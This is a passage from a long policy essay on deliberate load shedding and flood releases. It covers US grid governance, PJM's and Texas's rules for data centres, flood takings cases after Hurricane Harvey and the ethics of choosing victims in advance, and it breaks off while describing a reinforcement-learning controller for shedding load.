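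Similar choices arise after a storm, when repair crews decide which line to fix first. Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Power Fairly*, simulated 24 hours of repairs on a standard test network with 33 connection points and six broken lines. The cheapest plan sent crews to areas with more demand and left one small area dark for 17 hours. A plan that maximized service to the worst-served area cut that outage to 10 hours, but it served 5.8 per cent less of the total demand and raised the cost of restoration by 52 per cent.

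Other fair plans cost up to 88 per cent more than the cheapest one. Some of these focused less on the worst-served place than the 52 per cent plan did, so a stronger commitment to fairness did not always cost more. When Mao and colleagues capped the extra cost at 25 to 50 per cent, the plans that balanced service between places cost only 8.64 per cent more. They gave the worst-served place the equivalent of about 10 hours of full service in the day, compared with 7 under the cheapest plan and 14 under the fairest. That was nearly half the improvement the fairest plan achieved, and the rest was expensive because it required repairing the lines in a different order.

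Giving priority to more vulnerable people was easier where homes were already connected but power was short, because the operator could move supply towards them without changing the repair schedule. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026) deals with an earlier step, dividing the network among repair centres. Each centre exchanges information with its neighbours and adjusts its region until the division meets a set definition of fairness, so no central computer needs data on the whole network.

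The costs in the repair simulation would not carry over directly to a real city. Mao and colleagues assigned the vulnerability scores at random and gave their model the full extent of the damage at the start. Real crews often discover how badly a line is broken only when they reach it, and by then they may have followed a fair schedule to the wrong place.

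## Who approves the rules and how they are revised

In North America, public bodies decide how much load a utility must be able to cut and how quickly. The utility usually decides whose power to cut, and few people outside it see the list of feeders to be spared. A street that shares a feeder with a hospital may keep its power in a blackout, but only if that feeder is on the list.

### From Congress to a feeder list

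Congress made reliability standards compulsory in 2005, two years after a blackout that hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. NERC writes the standards, and a draft normally needs a two-thirds majority in a weighted vote of utilities, generators, customers and other groups. FERC, the federal energy regulator, can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it can't write one itself. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’* that FERC had set deadlines in July for reliability standards on data centres.

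Under PRC-006, the standard for frequency relays, a regional planner chooses the relay settings and how much load to shed at each step. The planner is often also the grid operator, such as PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Each utility must provide its share of the load in each step and chooses which feeders to disconnect.

Manual cuts work similarly. A separate NERC standard requires operators to plan for them and to avoid, as far as practical, feeders that serve critical loads or carry frequency relays. The grid operator orders the total amount of load to be cut, and utility staff choose the feeders.

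| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| FERC | Whether to approve a standard |
| NERC | What the standard requires |
| Regional planner or grid operator | Relay settings and the size of each step; total megawatts to cut in a shortage |
| State regulator | Terms of retail service, and sometimes which kinds of customer to protect |
| Utility | Which feeders to cut |

Anyone can read the standards, and NERC publishes its drafts and votes, but utilities generally keep their feeder lists confidential for security reasons. A resident who thinks her street loses power too often has nobody obvious to complain to. FERC and NERC did not choose her feeder, the state regulator has probably never seen the list, and the utility can truthfully reply that it followed the standard.

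### How a federal dam manual gets its signature

The Army sets the rules for using flood storage in any reservoir built wholly or partly with federal money, even if someone else owns the dam. Section 7 of the Flood Control Act of 1944 gives it this authority. A district office of the Army Corps of Engineers drafts the manual containing the rules. Its engineers test the proposed releases against past floods and consult the dam's owner, water suppliers, the states and other federal agencies.

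A 1990 law requires the Corps to give the public significant opportunities to take part, including public hearings. A major change also needs an environmental review that compares it with alternatives. The commander of the regional Corps division, which oversees the district, then approves the manual. This approval chain is shorter than the one for load shedding, and the people who sign the manual know which towns it will affect.

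Geography helps explain why flood-control rules are more open than load-shedding plans. Who is at risk below a dam depends on where the river runs, so publishing the rule reveals little about that. Feeders, however, are largely interchangeable. A utility could swap a hundred of them without changing the plan's performance, and the people now more likely to lose power would have no reason to notice.

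The public process can be slow. The Corps did not replace the 1958 master manual for the river basin shared by Alabama, Florida and Georgia until 2017. It began revising its Missouri River master manual in 1989 and finished in 2004. Revising a manual reopens the question of who gets water and who gets flooded, so anyone who benefits from the old rule has a reason to prolong the discussion. The delay also protects people who would lose from a hasty change.

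Operators who cannot wait for the manual to be revised can ask for a deviation, temporary permission to depart from it. In an emergency they may act first and report afterwards. Deviations can also serve as trials. Operators at Lake Mendocino in California used them to test forecast-based releases while its 1959 manual was still in force.

### Texas brings large customers within reach

Demand from new data centres has made the order of disconnection a political question. Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new customers that draw 75 MW or more. Utilities must be able to cut power to these customers during firm load shed, when operators disconnect customers who have not agreed to be cut off. In August 2026 the state's utility regulator proposed a rule to implement the law.

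Customers as large as a data centre often connect directly to the transmission network instead of a neighbourhood feeder. A rotation pool made up of feeders can therefore leave them out, so a data centre may run at full power while the homes around it lose power in turn.

Being able to cut a customer is different from cutting that customer first. Suppose an operator must shed 20 GW from a rotation pool of 28 GW and cannot cut another 5 GW of data centres outside the pool.

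| Treatment of the data centres | Time off for ordinary feeders | Time off for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | 71% | 0% |
| Take equal turns | 61% | 61% |
| Cut first | 54% | 100% |

The load-shedding requirement in Senate Bill 6 moves Texas out of the first row, but a utility could meet it with either of the other two rows. In an emergency, and after reasonable notice, the law also lets ERCOT require large customers with enough back-up generation to run it or reduce their demand. This can spare households a power cut while keeping a data centre powered.

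Texas could do all this with one law because most of the state has its own grid. FERC's reliability standards apply there, but FERC does not regulate ERCOT's wholesale market as it does PJM's. The state legislature can therefore instruct the grid operator, the retail regulator and the utilities.

### PJM's plan to cut new data centres first

PJM deals with many legislatures, and it is short of generation. In July 2026 it held an auction to pay power stations to be available in 2028/29. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that PJM bought 138,318 MW, 6,831 MW less than its target, and that only 525 MW came from new plants and upgrades. The target includes spare capacity for breakdowns and extreme weather, so PJM would not have to cut 6,831 MW on an ordinary evening. But shortages would be more likely than under its planning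 standard, which allows for about one in ten years.

PJM's independent market monitor wanted new data centres to wait in a queue until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them, RTO Insider reports. PJM's board preferred to connect them and cut their power if supplies ran short. Data centres would start earning sooner under the board's approach but would risk interruptions, whereas developers could plan around the delay from a queue. The monitor complained to FERC, which denied the complaint.

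On 13 August, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve an Interim Resource Adequacy Service. It would apply to customers of 50 MW or more that start up after 1 June 2027, unless they bring enough new generating capacity to cover their peak demand or a special round of capacity purchases covers them.

If PJM expected supply to fall short of its required reserves, or needed to prevent cascading outages, it would tell distribution companies in the affected zones how many megawatts of demand to cut. The companies would then have the uncovered new customers reduce their demand or switch to back-up generators. According to the American Public Power Association, this would happen before any traditional customers, including households, were shut off.

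PJM already has arrangements with customers who volunteer to reduce their demand when supplies are tight. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* reports that PJM would call on the uncovered new loads before some of these volunteers. This reverses the usual order, in which operators use willing customers first. PJM could reply that a developer who connects without bringing capacity has accepted this condition.

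Under its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), PJM would also leave these customers out when calculating how much capacity to buy, starting with the auction for 2029/30. Leaving them out would keep their demand from raising the price that everyone else pays. It would also make part of the shortage deliberate, because PJM would be planning a system too small to serve them on the worst days.

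The Texas example shows why the plan might appeal to households. Suppose the 5 GW of data centres are new, and the operator would have had to shed only 15 GW without them. If the operator cuts them first, ordinary feeders are off 54 per cent of the time, the same as if the data centres had never connected. This argument is weaker if the shortage has another cause, such as the closure of old power stations. PJM tried to address this by limiting the service to years in which uncovered new loads caused the shortfall.

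### FERC's two objections

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads on 9 October, including the interim service and the rules on bringing new capacity. It found that the plan intruded on state powers and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

The objection about state powers concerns the line between wholesale and retail electricity. Federal law gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and leaves retail service to the states. A data centre of any size that buys its power from a local utility is a retail customer. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, FERC acknowledged in June that states would still regulate the terms of retail sales to large customers.

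PJM had argued that its plan respected this line. According to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*, PJM would assign each zone a number of megawatts, and states and distribution companies would decide how individual customers reduced their demand. PJM also pointed out that states would keep control of retail load-reduction plans and decide how to share the costs. It offered to help develop model retail terms that state regulators could choose to adopt.

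In an order quoted by Gayed, FERC objected that several provisions would "place obligations directly on eligible new large loads", most of which were retail customers, and would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed".

FERC's description seems closer to how the plan would have worked. In an ordinary shortage, PJM also orders a number of megawatts, and a utility can cut any feeders its own rules allow to meet that order. Under the interim service, PJM's federal tariff would have defined which group had to be cut first and left the details to the states. A distribution company could still have chosen among the data centres in that group, but it could not have spared them all and cut an old steel mill instead.

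PJM compared its plan to a service in the Southwest Power Pool, a neighbouring grid. There, a company that buys transmission service for a large customer can receive power on the condition that the operator may interrupt it whenever necessary until enough generation or network capacity is available. Because this condition applies to the company buying the service, it may be easier to fit under federal authority, although the same building could lose power under either arrangement.

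PJM argued that treating large new loads as a separate class was not discriminatory, because they arrived without new capacity when the grid was already short, and they could avoid being cut off by bringing their own. But two identical 60 MW data centres, one opened in May 2027 and the other in July, would put the same strain on the grid, and PJM would cut off only the one that opened in July.

A cut-off date can still be reasonable, because the owner of the July data centre would have known the rule before opening and could have bought capacity, while the owner of the May one had no such warning. But this reasoning rests on what owners knew and could have done, so it holds only if new capacity is available to buy. If developers can't get a power station built before 2030, the option to bring one in 2027 is of little use to them.

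FERC accepted the 50 MW definition of a large load, which it had suggested in June (FERC, 2026), and a registry of such customers. PJM had wanted the registry partly to identify which sites could reduce their demand or switch to back-up generators, so it now has much of the information that the rejected plan required. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) attributes most of the rejection to state powers, which suggests that a revised plan would need a different legal basis more than a different threshold.

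For now, FERC's decision leaves the order of power cuts largely to the states, as SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) reports. The states share one grid but could choose different orders. If one state cuts power to data centres first and its neighbour rotates cuts between data centres and homes, a household's risk of losing power in a regional shortage will depend partly on which state it is in.

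### An emergency order and a new filing

Four days after FERC's decision, a federal emergency order temporarily allowed something close to what FERC had refused to make a standing rule. According to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026), the order authorized a distributor to direct large customers to use back-up power if necessary. The government had issued similar orders during a winter storm in January, letting ERCOT and other operators call on back-up generators at data centres.

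Emergency orders of this kind normally rest on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the government act without notice or a hearing. That makes them useful in a crisis, but the people affected may have had no chance to object. PJM, by contrast, had spent months consulting states and companies about a plan that then failed.

Switching to back-up power is a smaller sacrifice than losing power. A data centre with working generators can keep running, and the switch relieves the grid as much as disconnecting it would. However, many of these generators burn diesel, so some of the harm moves to people who breathe the exhaust. These people are unlikely to be on any list of customers whose supply the order affects.

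PJM returned to FERC in November with a proposal to study connection requests from large loads and new generators together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. If data centres and power stations come online together, PJM should need to cut off power to fewer customers. But new power stations are often late, and the review would not determine who loses power when that happens.

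### Reviews that come round on a schedule

PRC-006 requires a reassessment every five years, and utilities send the planner updated data every year. If the frequency falls far enough that the relays should have operated, the planner has a year to assess what happened. If it finds a flaw in the programme, it must consider that flaw in a new design assessment within two years of the event.

These reviews are good at finding programmes that shed too little load. The planner needs to know how many megawatts each relay controls and the frequency at which it trips, but not who lives on the feeder. A utility could therefore replace a street of offices with a street of elderly residents in the first step of load shedding and still pass, provided both used the same amount of power.

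Army regulations call for a review of each dam manual at least every ten years. The reviewers can conclude that the old manual still works, which is easier than starting a revision that may take 15 years. It is therefore hard to tell from a manual's age whether anyone has checked it.

More frequent reviews do not solve this if they cover the wrong things. Britain reviews its list of protected sites every two years and can remove a factory that has closed, but this won't identify a clinic that never applied to be listed.

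### What Britain changed after 2019

A failure can prompt a broader review. After the August 2019 blackout, Ofgem and the government's energy emergencies committee examined the generators, the reserves and the train software as well as the relays. Much of the follow-up work concerned events before the relays act.

To stop small generators from disconnecting as they had in 2019, the industry sped up a programme that paid many owners to change their protection settings, and made the new settings compulsory from September 2022. The new settings tolerate a frequency fall of 1 Hz per second, eight times the old limit. In 2020 the system operator also introduced a reserve that can respond fully within about a second, which would have helped in the first moments of the 2019 event.

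The method for deciding how much reserve to hold also changed. Since 2021 the system operator has regularly published, for Ofgem's approval, assessments of which combinations of failures it should guard against and what that would cost. Ofgem can now weigh the cost of extra reserves against the chance of another disconnection, although customers still can't choose whether to pay for those reserves.

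These reforms do more to reduce the chance that relays will cut anyone off than to change who would be cut off. Redesigning the disconnection scheme would require many more relays, and even the rules for fast manual cuts were still only proposals in 2025.

Feeder lists may be harder to check when the grid is reliable, because a scheme that operates once in a decade gives engineers few chances to discover that an airport is on the wrong circuit. A drill can't safely disconnect a million people, so the utility has to find such mistakes in its records. It had a record for Newcastle airport, but evidently no one used it to move the airport to another circuit.

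Reviews after a failure also work only if somebody is required to act on them. Many Texas gas facilities still had no protection in 2021, ten years after an inquiry raised the problem.

### Changes that nobody reviews

The people who bear the loss can change without anyone amending the rule. Suppose a dialysis clinic opens in a former shop on a feeder that the relays disconnect first. The feeder's demand hardly changes, so the utility's yearly data look the same, but cutting the feeder's power would now do more harm.

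Small errors of this kind add up. Suppose a utility has 400 feeders on its disconnection lists, and each year 2 per cent of them gain a site that ought to have protection. That makes eight new cases a year. If half of those sites never apply for protection, 20 feeders will be wrongly listed by the time of a five-year review. Reviewers may still miss them if they count only megawatts.

New solar panels can also reduce how much load a utility sheds by disconnecting a feeder, even if the feeder's customers stay the same. The utility can detect this in annual data if it measures demand at the right times, but a measurement from a winter evening won't show the reduction at noon.

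A dam release that did no damage when the Corps wrote the manual may now flood a street built downstream since then. Silt can also build up in the river, so that the same flow reaches a higher level. These changes happen without the division commander's approval, and upgrading or retraining a forecasting model may not require it either.

Thresholds also create gaps. A developer could keep a site at 49 MW to stay below PJM's definition of a large load, or at 74 MW to stay below the one in Texas. PJM's rejected plan would have covered new demand that pushed an existing site over 50 MW for the first time. Read literally, that provision did not cover an expansion at a site already above 50 MW unless the expansion itself counted as a large load. A 60 MW data centre that grew to 200 MW might then have stayed behind a new one half its size in the order of cuts.

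Utilities could catch more of these changes by checking the lists whenever a customer connects or changes its supply. Senate Bill 6 does this for the largest new customers in Texas, since the utility has to work out, before they connect, how it would cut their power. Smaller customers may never trigger a check. When the clinic takes over the shop's electricity account, the utility may learn only the new name on the bill.

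## Liability, compensation and the moral case against choosing victims in advance

If a clinic lost power in a blackout, its owner would probably recover nothing from the utility or the grid operator. A homeowner has a much better claim if a federal dam floods her house under a written rule, at least in the United States, where the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

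### When a flood counts as a taking

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay owners fairly when it takes their property for a public purpose. Usually the government buys the land it needs, by force of law if the owner refuses. But it can also take property without buying it, for instance by building a dam that floods a farm. The owner then has to sue and show that she had a property right and that the government took it.

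A taking is different from a tort, an ordinary wrong such as negligence. The difference can decide a flood case, because the 1928 law that created the Birds Point floodway also shields the federal government from ordinary damages claims over floodwater. An owner who proves only that engineers were careless gets nothing, but she may win a takings claim if she proves that they deliberately flooded her land for the good of others.

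Until 2012 it was uncertain whether temporary flooding could be a taking under the Fifth Amendment. Between 1993 and 2000 the Army Corps of Engineers repeatedly departed from a dam's water control manual, partly to help farmers, and kept the river high for longer than usual. The flooding destroyed about 18 million board feet of timber on an Arkansas wildlife agency's land. Ginsburg (2012) wrote for the Supreme Court in *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* that temporary flooding is not automatically exempt from the amendment. The vote was 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Arkansas Game & Fish Commission v. United States*.

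Under the ruling, judges in each case weigh how long the flooding lasted, how severe it was, whether the government intended or could have foreseen it, what kind of land was flooded, and what the owner could reasonably have expected. A written release rule weakens the government's position at least on foreseeability, because it is good evidence that somebody foresaw the flood.

### The owners above and below Houston's dams

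In 1948 the Corps finished the Addicks and Barker dams, about 17 miles west of Houston, whose reservoirs are normally dry. Planners considered buying all the land that would flood in the storm they were designing for, which had 31.4 inches of rain. They recommended buying only the lower part, because the interest saved would exceed the probable damage. That calculation works for the government only if someone else bears the damage. The Corps later recognized that it would eventually have to flood private land to protect the city.

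Hurricane Harvey dropped an average of about 31 inches of rain on the area above the dams in August 2017, very close to the design storm. The water rose six feet above the level of the government's land at Addicks and more than six feet above it at Barker.

Homes below the dams flooded for a different reason. Some houses there take in water when the dams' combined release exceeds 3,000 cubic feet a second, so the Corps had limited releases to 2,000 since 1984. But its 2012 manual called for larger releases if the reservoirs passed set levels and were still rising. Around midnight on 28 August 2017, the Corps used this provision for the first time. Two days later it was releasing 13,800 cubic feet a second.

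| | Upstream owners | Downstream owners |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of flooding | Stored water spread beyond government land | Corps opened the gates under the 2012 rule |
| Buildings affected | About 10,000 | Nearly 10,000, by their lawyers' estimate |
| Rulings on liability | For the owners in 2019; upheld in December 2025 | Against the owners in 2020; reversed in 2022; for the owners in April 2026 |
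| Compensation | $454,535 for six test properties, partly set aside on appeal | Still to be set when the judge ruled |

The figures for buildings come from Insurance Journal (2022) and ABC13's *Judge sides with homeowners downstream from reservoirs impacted during Hurricane Harvey*.

Judge Loren Smith dismissed the downstream case in 2020 and blamed the hurricane, which he called an "Act of God" (The Texas Tribune, 2020). After an appeals court sent the case back, he found the government liable on 12 test properties (Smith, 2026, *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Control Reservoirs*).

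The government's best argument was that these houses would have flooded more deeply if nobody had built the dams. Smith instead compared the flood with what would have happened if the Corps had kept the gates closed, treating the 2012 rule as a separate decision from building the dams. Otherwise the government could use decades of past protection to justify flooding people without paying them.

A government expert estimated that keeping the gates closed would have flooded the upstream owners more deeply and sent 5,700 cubic feet a second around the end of Addicks onto other properties. Somebody could therefore have claimed compensation whatever the Corps did. Takings law concerns who should bear the loss from a decision, even when the decision is right. The downstream owners never argued that opening the gates was unreasonable. The flooded residents of Brisbane, by contrast, had to prove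 that the engineers at Wivenhoe were negligent, and their case against the dam's owner failed.

### Why a plan weakens the defence of necessity

A government does not always have to pay for property it destroys in an emergency. American courts have denied compensation when officials pulled down houses to stop a city fire, and when an army burned oil depots before the enemy could capture them. In Houston, the government argued that a dam failure would have put 600,000 lives at risk.

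Smith replied that no failure was imminent. The water at Addicks peaked at 109.1 feet, and the Corps's analysis put the risk of failure at zero below 111.6 feet. The colonel who ordered the releases testified that he could not wait for imminent danger, because by then a dam is almost impossible to save.

Both men could be right, which creates a problem for anyone writing a trigger. A good rule acts before the dam is in danger, so an official who follows it cannot easily claim that the danger forced him to act. A government that waited until the dam was cracking might have a better defence, but failing to plan would not necessarily protect it. Smith also objected that the Corps had been under instructions since 1966 to acquire the land it might need, and had bought none downstream.

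The upstream owners won on similar grounds. In *Ablan v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected the necessity defence because the government had moved water between private citizens, helping some and harming others. The judges also found that a single flood was enough for a permanent taking. The Corps could foresee flooding the same land again, so it had in effect acquired a flowage easement, the right to flood that land. Smith reached the same conclusion about the downstream land, where the 2012 rule remained in the manual.

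In principle, the upstream owners can recover compensation for the fall in their property's value and for damage to buildings and belongings. One tenant also recovered the value of the six months left on a cheap lease. But the Federal Circuit disallowed compensation for a landlord's lost rent and for the cost of temporary housing during repairs. It also let the government deduct emergency aid that the owners had received for the same losses.

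The six test awards ranged from $1,401 to $195,550. A lawyer for the owners told Insurance Journal that the total for all upstream properties could reach $1.67 billion, which he called a rough estimate. Multiplying the average award by 10,000 gives only about $760 million, and the appeal has since removed parts of those awards. Many owners may get nothing, because the courts refused to let the test cases become a class action and the usual deadline for such claims is six years.

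The government may still try to overturn the upstream ruling. In July, the Solicitor General said in the *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2026) that officials had not decided whether to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Chief Justice gave them until 4 September (U.S. Supreme Court, *United States, Applicant v. Christina Banker, et al*, 2026).

### Missouri farmers and Texas households

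The Birds Point landowners had a weaker claim than the Houston owners, because the government had already bought the right to flood most of the floodway. Later buyers are bound by that right and can recover only for damage beyond what it covers. Landowners sued in *Big Oak Farms v. United States*, and in 2012 a judge dismissed takings claims, ruling that a single flood was not enough to count as a taking. The Supreme Court's Arkansas decision later that year undercut this reasoning, and the Houston rulings undercut it further. A standing plan to flood the same place again would now help the takings claim of an owner who had never sold an easement.

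People who lost power in Texas in 2021 have had far less success. In June 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that ERCOT, the grid operator, has sovereign immunity, which protects a state from most lawsuits over money. ERCOT is a private non-profit corporation, but the majority treated it as part of the state because it performs a public function and is controlled by the legislature and the utility regulator. The lawsuits came from San Antonio's city utility and an investor in power stations, but the ruling also protects ERCOT from households' ordinary claims.

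The utilities that opened the breakers have no such immunity, but their terms of service exclude liability for ordinary negligence. In June 2025 the same court dismissed customers' nuisance claims against them but gave the customers another chance to allege gross negligence, which requires showing that a utility knew of an extreme risk and did not care. A customer could also claim that the blackout was a taking, since immunity does not bar a valid takings claim in Texas. But she would have to show that the state took her property when it stopped supplying a service, which is much harder than showing that her home was flooded.

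A family whose pipes burst because a utility cut its power may recover nothing, while one whose floors were ruined by a federal reservoir may recover the cost of replacing them. Neither system compensates well for deaths. Takings claims cover property, and federal immunity from flood claims blocks most other routes to compensation.

There is a reasonable case for treating flood losses and power cuts differently. Everyone on a grid benefits when it survives, and if the cuts rotate, everyone takes a turn. Paying each household for a two-hour outage would mostly move money between the same people through their bills. In Texas, though, some utilities could not rotate the cuts, and the argument against compensation is weakest for the people who were left without power for days. After Britain's 2019 blackout, two power station owners and two distribution companies paid a total of £10.5 million,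 but the money went to a fund for charitable grants, not to the customers who had lost power.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lose

The moral case for deciding early begins with someone who does not know where she will be when the emergency comes. Suppose a flood would do 10 units of damage in each of ten districts, but if the authorities deliberately flooded district A, it would suffer 30 units and the other nine would stay dry.

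| Plan | Loss in A | Loss in each other district | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Flood A without payment | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Flood A and share its loss among the others | 0 | 3.3 | 30 |

Someone with an equal chance of living in any district would expect to lose 3 units under the plan without compensation, compared with 10 units with no plan. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a person in her position would choose the option with the best average outcome, so she would accept the plan. The philosopher John Rawls thought she would guard against the worst outcome, though he was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not single policies. By his reasoning she would refuse, because she could lose 30 units under the plan but only 10 without it. If the other districts pay for A's losses, both arguments favour the plan, so compensation may determine whether she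 has good reason to agree.

But the people of A know where they live. Residents of the Birds Point floodway knew they were on the losing side because the levees marked it out. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments of this kind on the grounds that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even if A's residents would have agreed without knowing where they would live, it doesn't follow that they agree now, and without payment they would be foolish to.

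A defender of floodways could answer that people who bought land there after 1928 did agree, and probably paid less for it. That argument is reasonable for a farming company whose lawyers had read the deed, but much less convincing for the founders of Pinhook, who could not buy land elsewhere. In Houston, the upstream owners did not even know that their houses stood inside a reservoir, and the hints on official maps were too small for an ordinary buyer to notice.

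Power cuts come closer to the imaginary lottery, since most households cannot tell whether their feeder will be cut in the next emergency. But the lists are fixed in advance, and people who share a circuit with a hospital are already protected. Because a utility can often swap one feeder for another, it has less excuse than a floodway's operator for sacrificing the same people first each time.

A written rule also leaves less room for panic and favouritism during the emergency, as it did at Birds Point, but favouritism can enter earlier, when officials write the rule or decide what to buy. The Corps considered buying land below the Houston dams but rejected the idea, partly because of the cost and partly because residents would have strongly opposed it. The Corps avoided that dispute, but residents learned of the risk only when they were flooded.

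Decisions made in advance are easier to challenge if people know about them. Missouri could challenge the floodway plan in court in 2011 because the plan was public. In Houston, Corps staff could not remember ever telling the public that the Corps might flood homes downstream under the 2012 rule. After a flood in 2016, the Corps had publicly promised not to open the dams far enough to flood those homes.

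### Who answers for a decision made years ago

*Tragic Choices* (1978), by Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, examines how societies hide such choices. It distinguishes deciding how much of a scarce good to provide from deciding who gets it, using examples such as kidney machines and exemption from military service. Once a society has decided how many kidney machines to buy, the shortage can look like a fact of nature, and attention shifts to the patients competing for them.

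Grids and rivers fit this description well. A regulator decides how much reserve power is worth paying for, and years later an engineer has to cut someone off because there is too little. The Houston planners decided how much land to buy, and seventy years later a colonel had to choose between neighbourhoods. In both cases people blame the later decision, although the earlier one made it necessary.

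Calabresi and Bobbitt also described ways of choosing recipients without stating a reason. A jury can decide without explaining its verdict, so nobody has to declare that one person matters more than another. A confidential list of feeders works in a similar way. Calabresi and Bobbitt argued that no method stays acceptable for long, because each offends some value the society holds, and people switch to another when they notice.

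Openness can also do harm. The Hebei leader who called his province a moat for Beijing caused outrage, although he was describing a policy that already existed. Calabresi and Bobbitt took this harm seriously because a society that publicly ranks its members may damage the belief that they are equals. That is a reason to describe a flood rule carefully, but it hardly justifies keeping the rule from people who could have bought insurance or lived somewhere else.

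Rules can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody seems to hold any. A Corps official testified in the Houston case that the releases were necessary "because the Manual dictated it to be done". The people who wrote the manual could have replied that they never ordered anyone to flood a particular house on a particular night. The manual did little to make officials answerable beforehand, but it helped the owners win nine years later because it proved to the judge that the government had planned the flood.

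### The hijacked aircraft and the automated car

A German court ruling limits the state's power to choose victims in advance. A 2005 law allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down on 15 February 2006. It held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, because doing so treats the passengers as objects and violates their dignity and right to life.

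The court held that a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be, even if the passengers were about to die anyway. It rejected as unrealistic the idea that people consent to being shot down when they board an aircraft. It also noted that a minister would have only minutes to decide and might be wrong about what was happening on board. The court's objection based on dignity did not apply to an aircraft carrying only the attackers.

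The German government's ethics commission on automated driving considered a related problem in 2017. It accepted that software should put human life ahead of property, and prohibited any choice between potential victims by age, sex or health. It also rejected offsetting victims against one another, but allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It reasoned that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so a program that lowers the risk equally for every road user was also in the interest of the person it eventually harms. The members did not fully agree on how far this reasoning extends.

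Flooding and disconnection differ from both cases, and from each other:

| | Hijacked aircraft | Floodway | Rotating power cut | Frequency relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Too late to help | Usually days | Often hours | None |
| Can people escape the harm? | No | Usually | Those with somewhere to go | No |
| Can the operator undo it? | No | Not until the flood falls | Yes, by reconnecting | Yes, by reconnecting |
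| Can money repair the loss? | No | Mostly | Mostly, if the cut is short | Mostly |

A floodway differs from the aircraft case as long as people can leave, because the state then sacrifices land and buildings, which it can pay for, to protect lives. If officials open a floodway knowing that people are trapped inside, the difference disappears, at least for those people. The flooding is therefore defensible partly because people can evacuate and the trigger gives them time to do so. The argument that the loss would have happened anyway could not justify killing a passenger, but it can reasonably reduce what the government owes for a field that was already under water.

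The commission's reasoning fits a floodway poorly because the plan, instead of lowering everyone's risk equally, raises it for one group whose addresses are known in advance. The commission also held that people who create a risk on the road must not sacrifice others who had no part in it. The farmers at Birds Point are not responsible for Cairo's location where two rivers meet, although they too benefit from federal levees in most years. By the same principle, it is easier to justify cutting off a data centre that helped cause a power shortage.

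Frequency relays come closest to what the commission would allow. They disconnect people without regard to who they are, and the cut is usually short and protects nearly everyone on the grid, including most of those disconnected, from something worse. The equal reduction in risk is only approximate, since a person on a home ventilator faces far more danger from the same half-hour outage than her neighbours do. A utility can reduce that difference by making sure she has a battery.

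A rotating power cut can begin as the same kind of shared risk but stop being shared if the same homes stay without power. In Texas, the operators did not know who would die, and they could have reconnected any single neighbourhood within minutes by cutting off another. But after two days of freezing weather, they knew that homes still without power were becoming dangerous. A utility that kept the same feeders off when it could safely have cut others could no longer defend its choice as a shared risk.

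## What handing these choices to AI would require

In Texas in 2021, some utilities could have shortened the longest outages if they had known which relay feeders they could safely add to the rotation. Software could work this out every few minutes and also choose the feeders. People would then have to decide which parts of the choice to keep for themselves.

### Four roles for AI

The smallest role for AI is to supply the forecast for a fixed trigger. AI can also advise an operator, who decides whether to act. In a larger role, it chooses which feeders to cut or gates to open, within limits people have approved. In the largest, it sets the priorities, such as how much a flooded farm matters compared with a flooded street.

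| Role | What people still decide | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | The trigger and who loses | Routine |
| Advising | Whether to follow the advice | Pilots and prototypes |
| Choosing within limits | The limits and the priorities | Mostly simulation |
| Setting priorities | Whether to switch the system on | Simulation, and only in part |

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to national weather services, has run a machine-learning model alongside its conventional one since February 2025. Even a forecast can affect who bears the losses, because the Maeslant Barrier stays open if the predicted water level at Rotterdam is 2.98 metres and closes if it is 3.02 metres.

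In July 2025, California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, a program that uses generative AI to analyse reports of out-of-service equipment. It gives engineers more information about the state of the network, but they still decide what to do.

BOS, the computer that closes the Maeslant Barrier, already chooses within approved limits, but it follows rules that people wrote. A learned controller learns its own rule through practice, and researchers have tested most of these controllers only in simulation.

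### How a controller learns to shed load

*Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller built to handle low voltage. After a short circuit, air-conditioner motors can stall and hold the voltage down for several seconds. Relays then shed load wherever the local voltage is too low, but they do not coordinate, so they may cut more than necessary.

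In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulated grid and receives a score, called a reward, after each one. Over many attempts, it learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. Designers must specify what the software can observe (the state), what it can do, and how to score the result.

Huang and colleagues gave their controller eight voltage readings and the share of load still connected at three substations. It saw the last ten sets of readings, so the state consisted of 110 numbers. Every tenth of a second, it could shed 20 per cent of the original load at any of the three substations, or do nothing, which gave it eight possible actions. The reward was the negative of a penalty:

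penalty = 260 × voltage shortfall + 150 × load shed + 3 × useless commands

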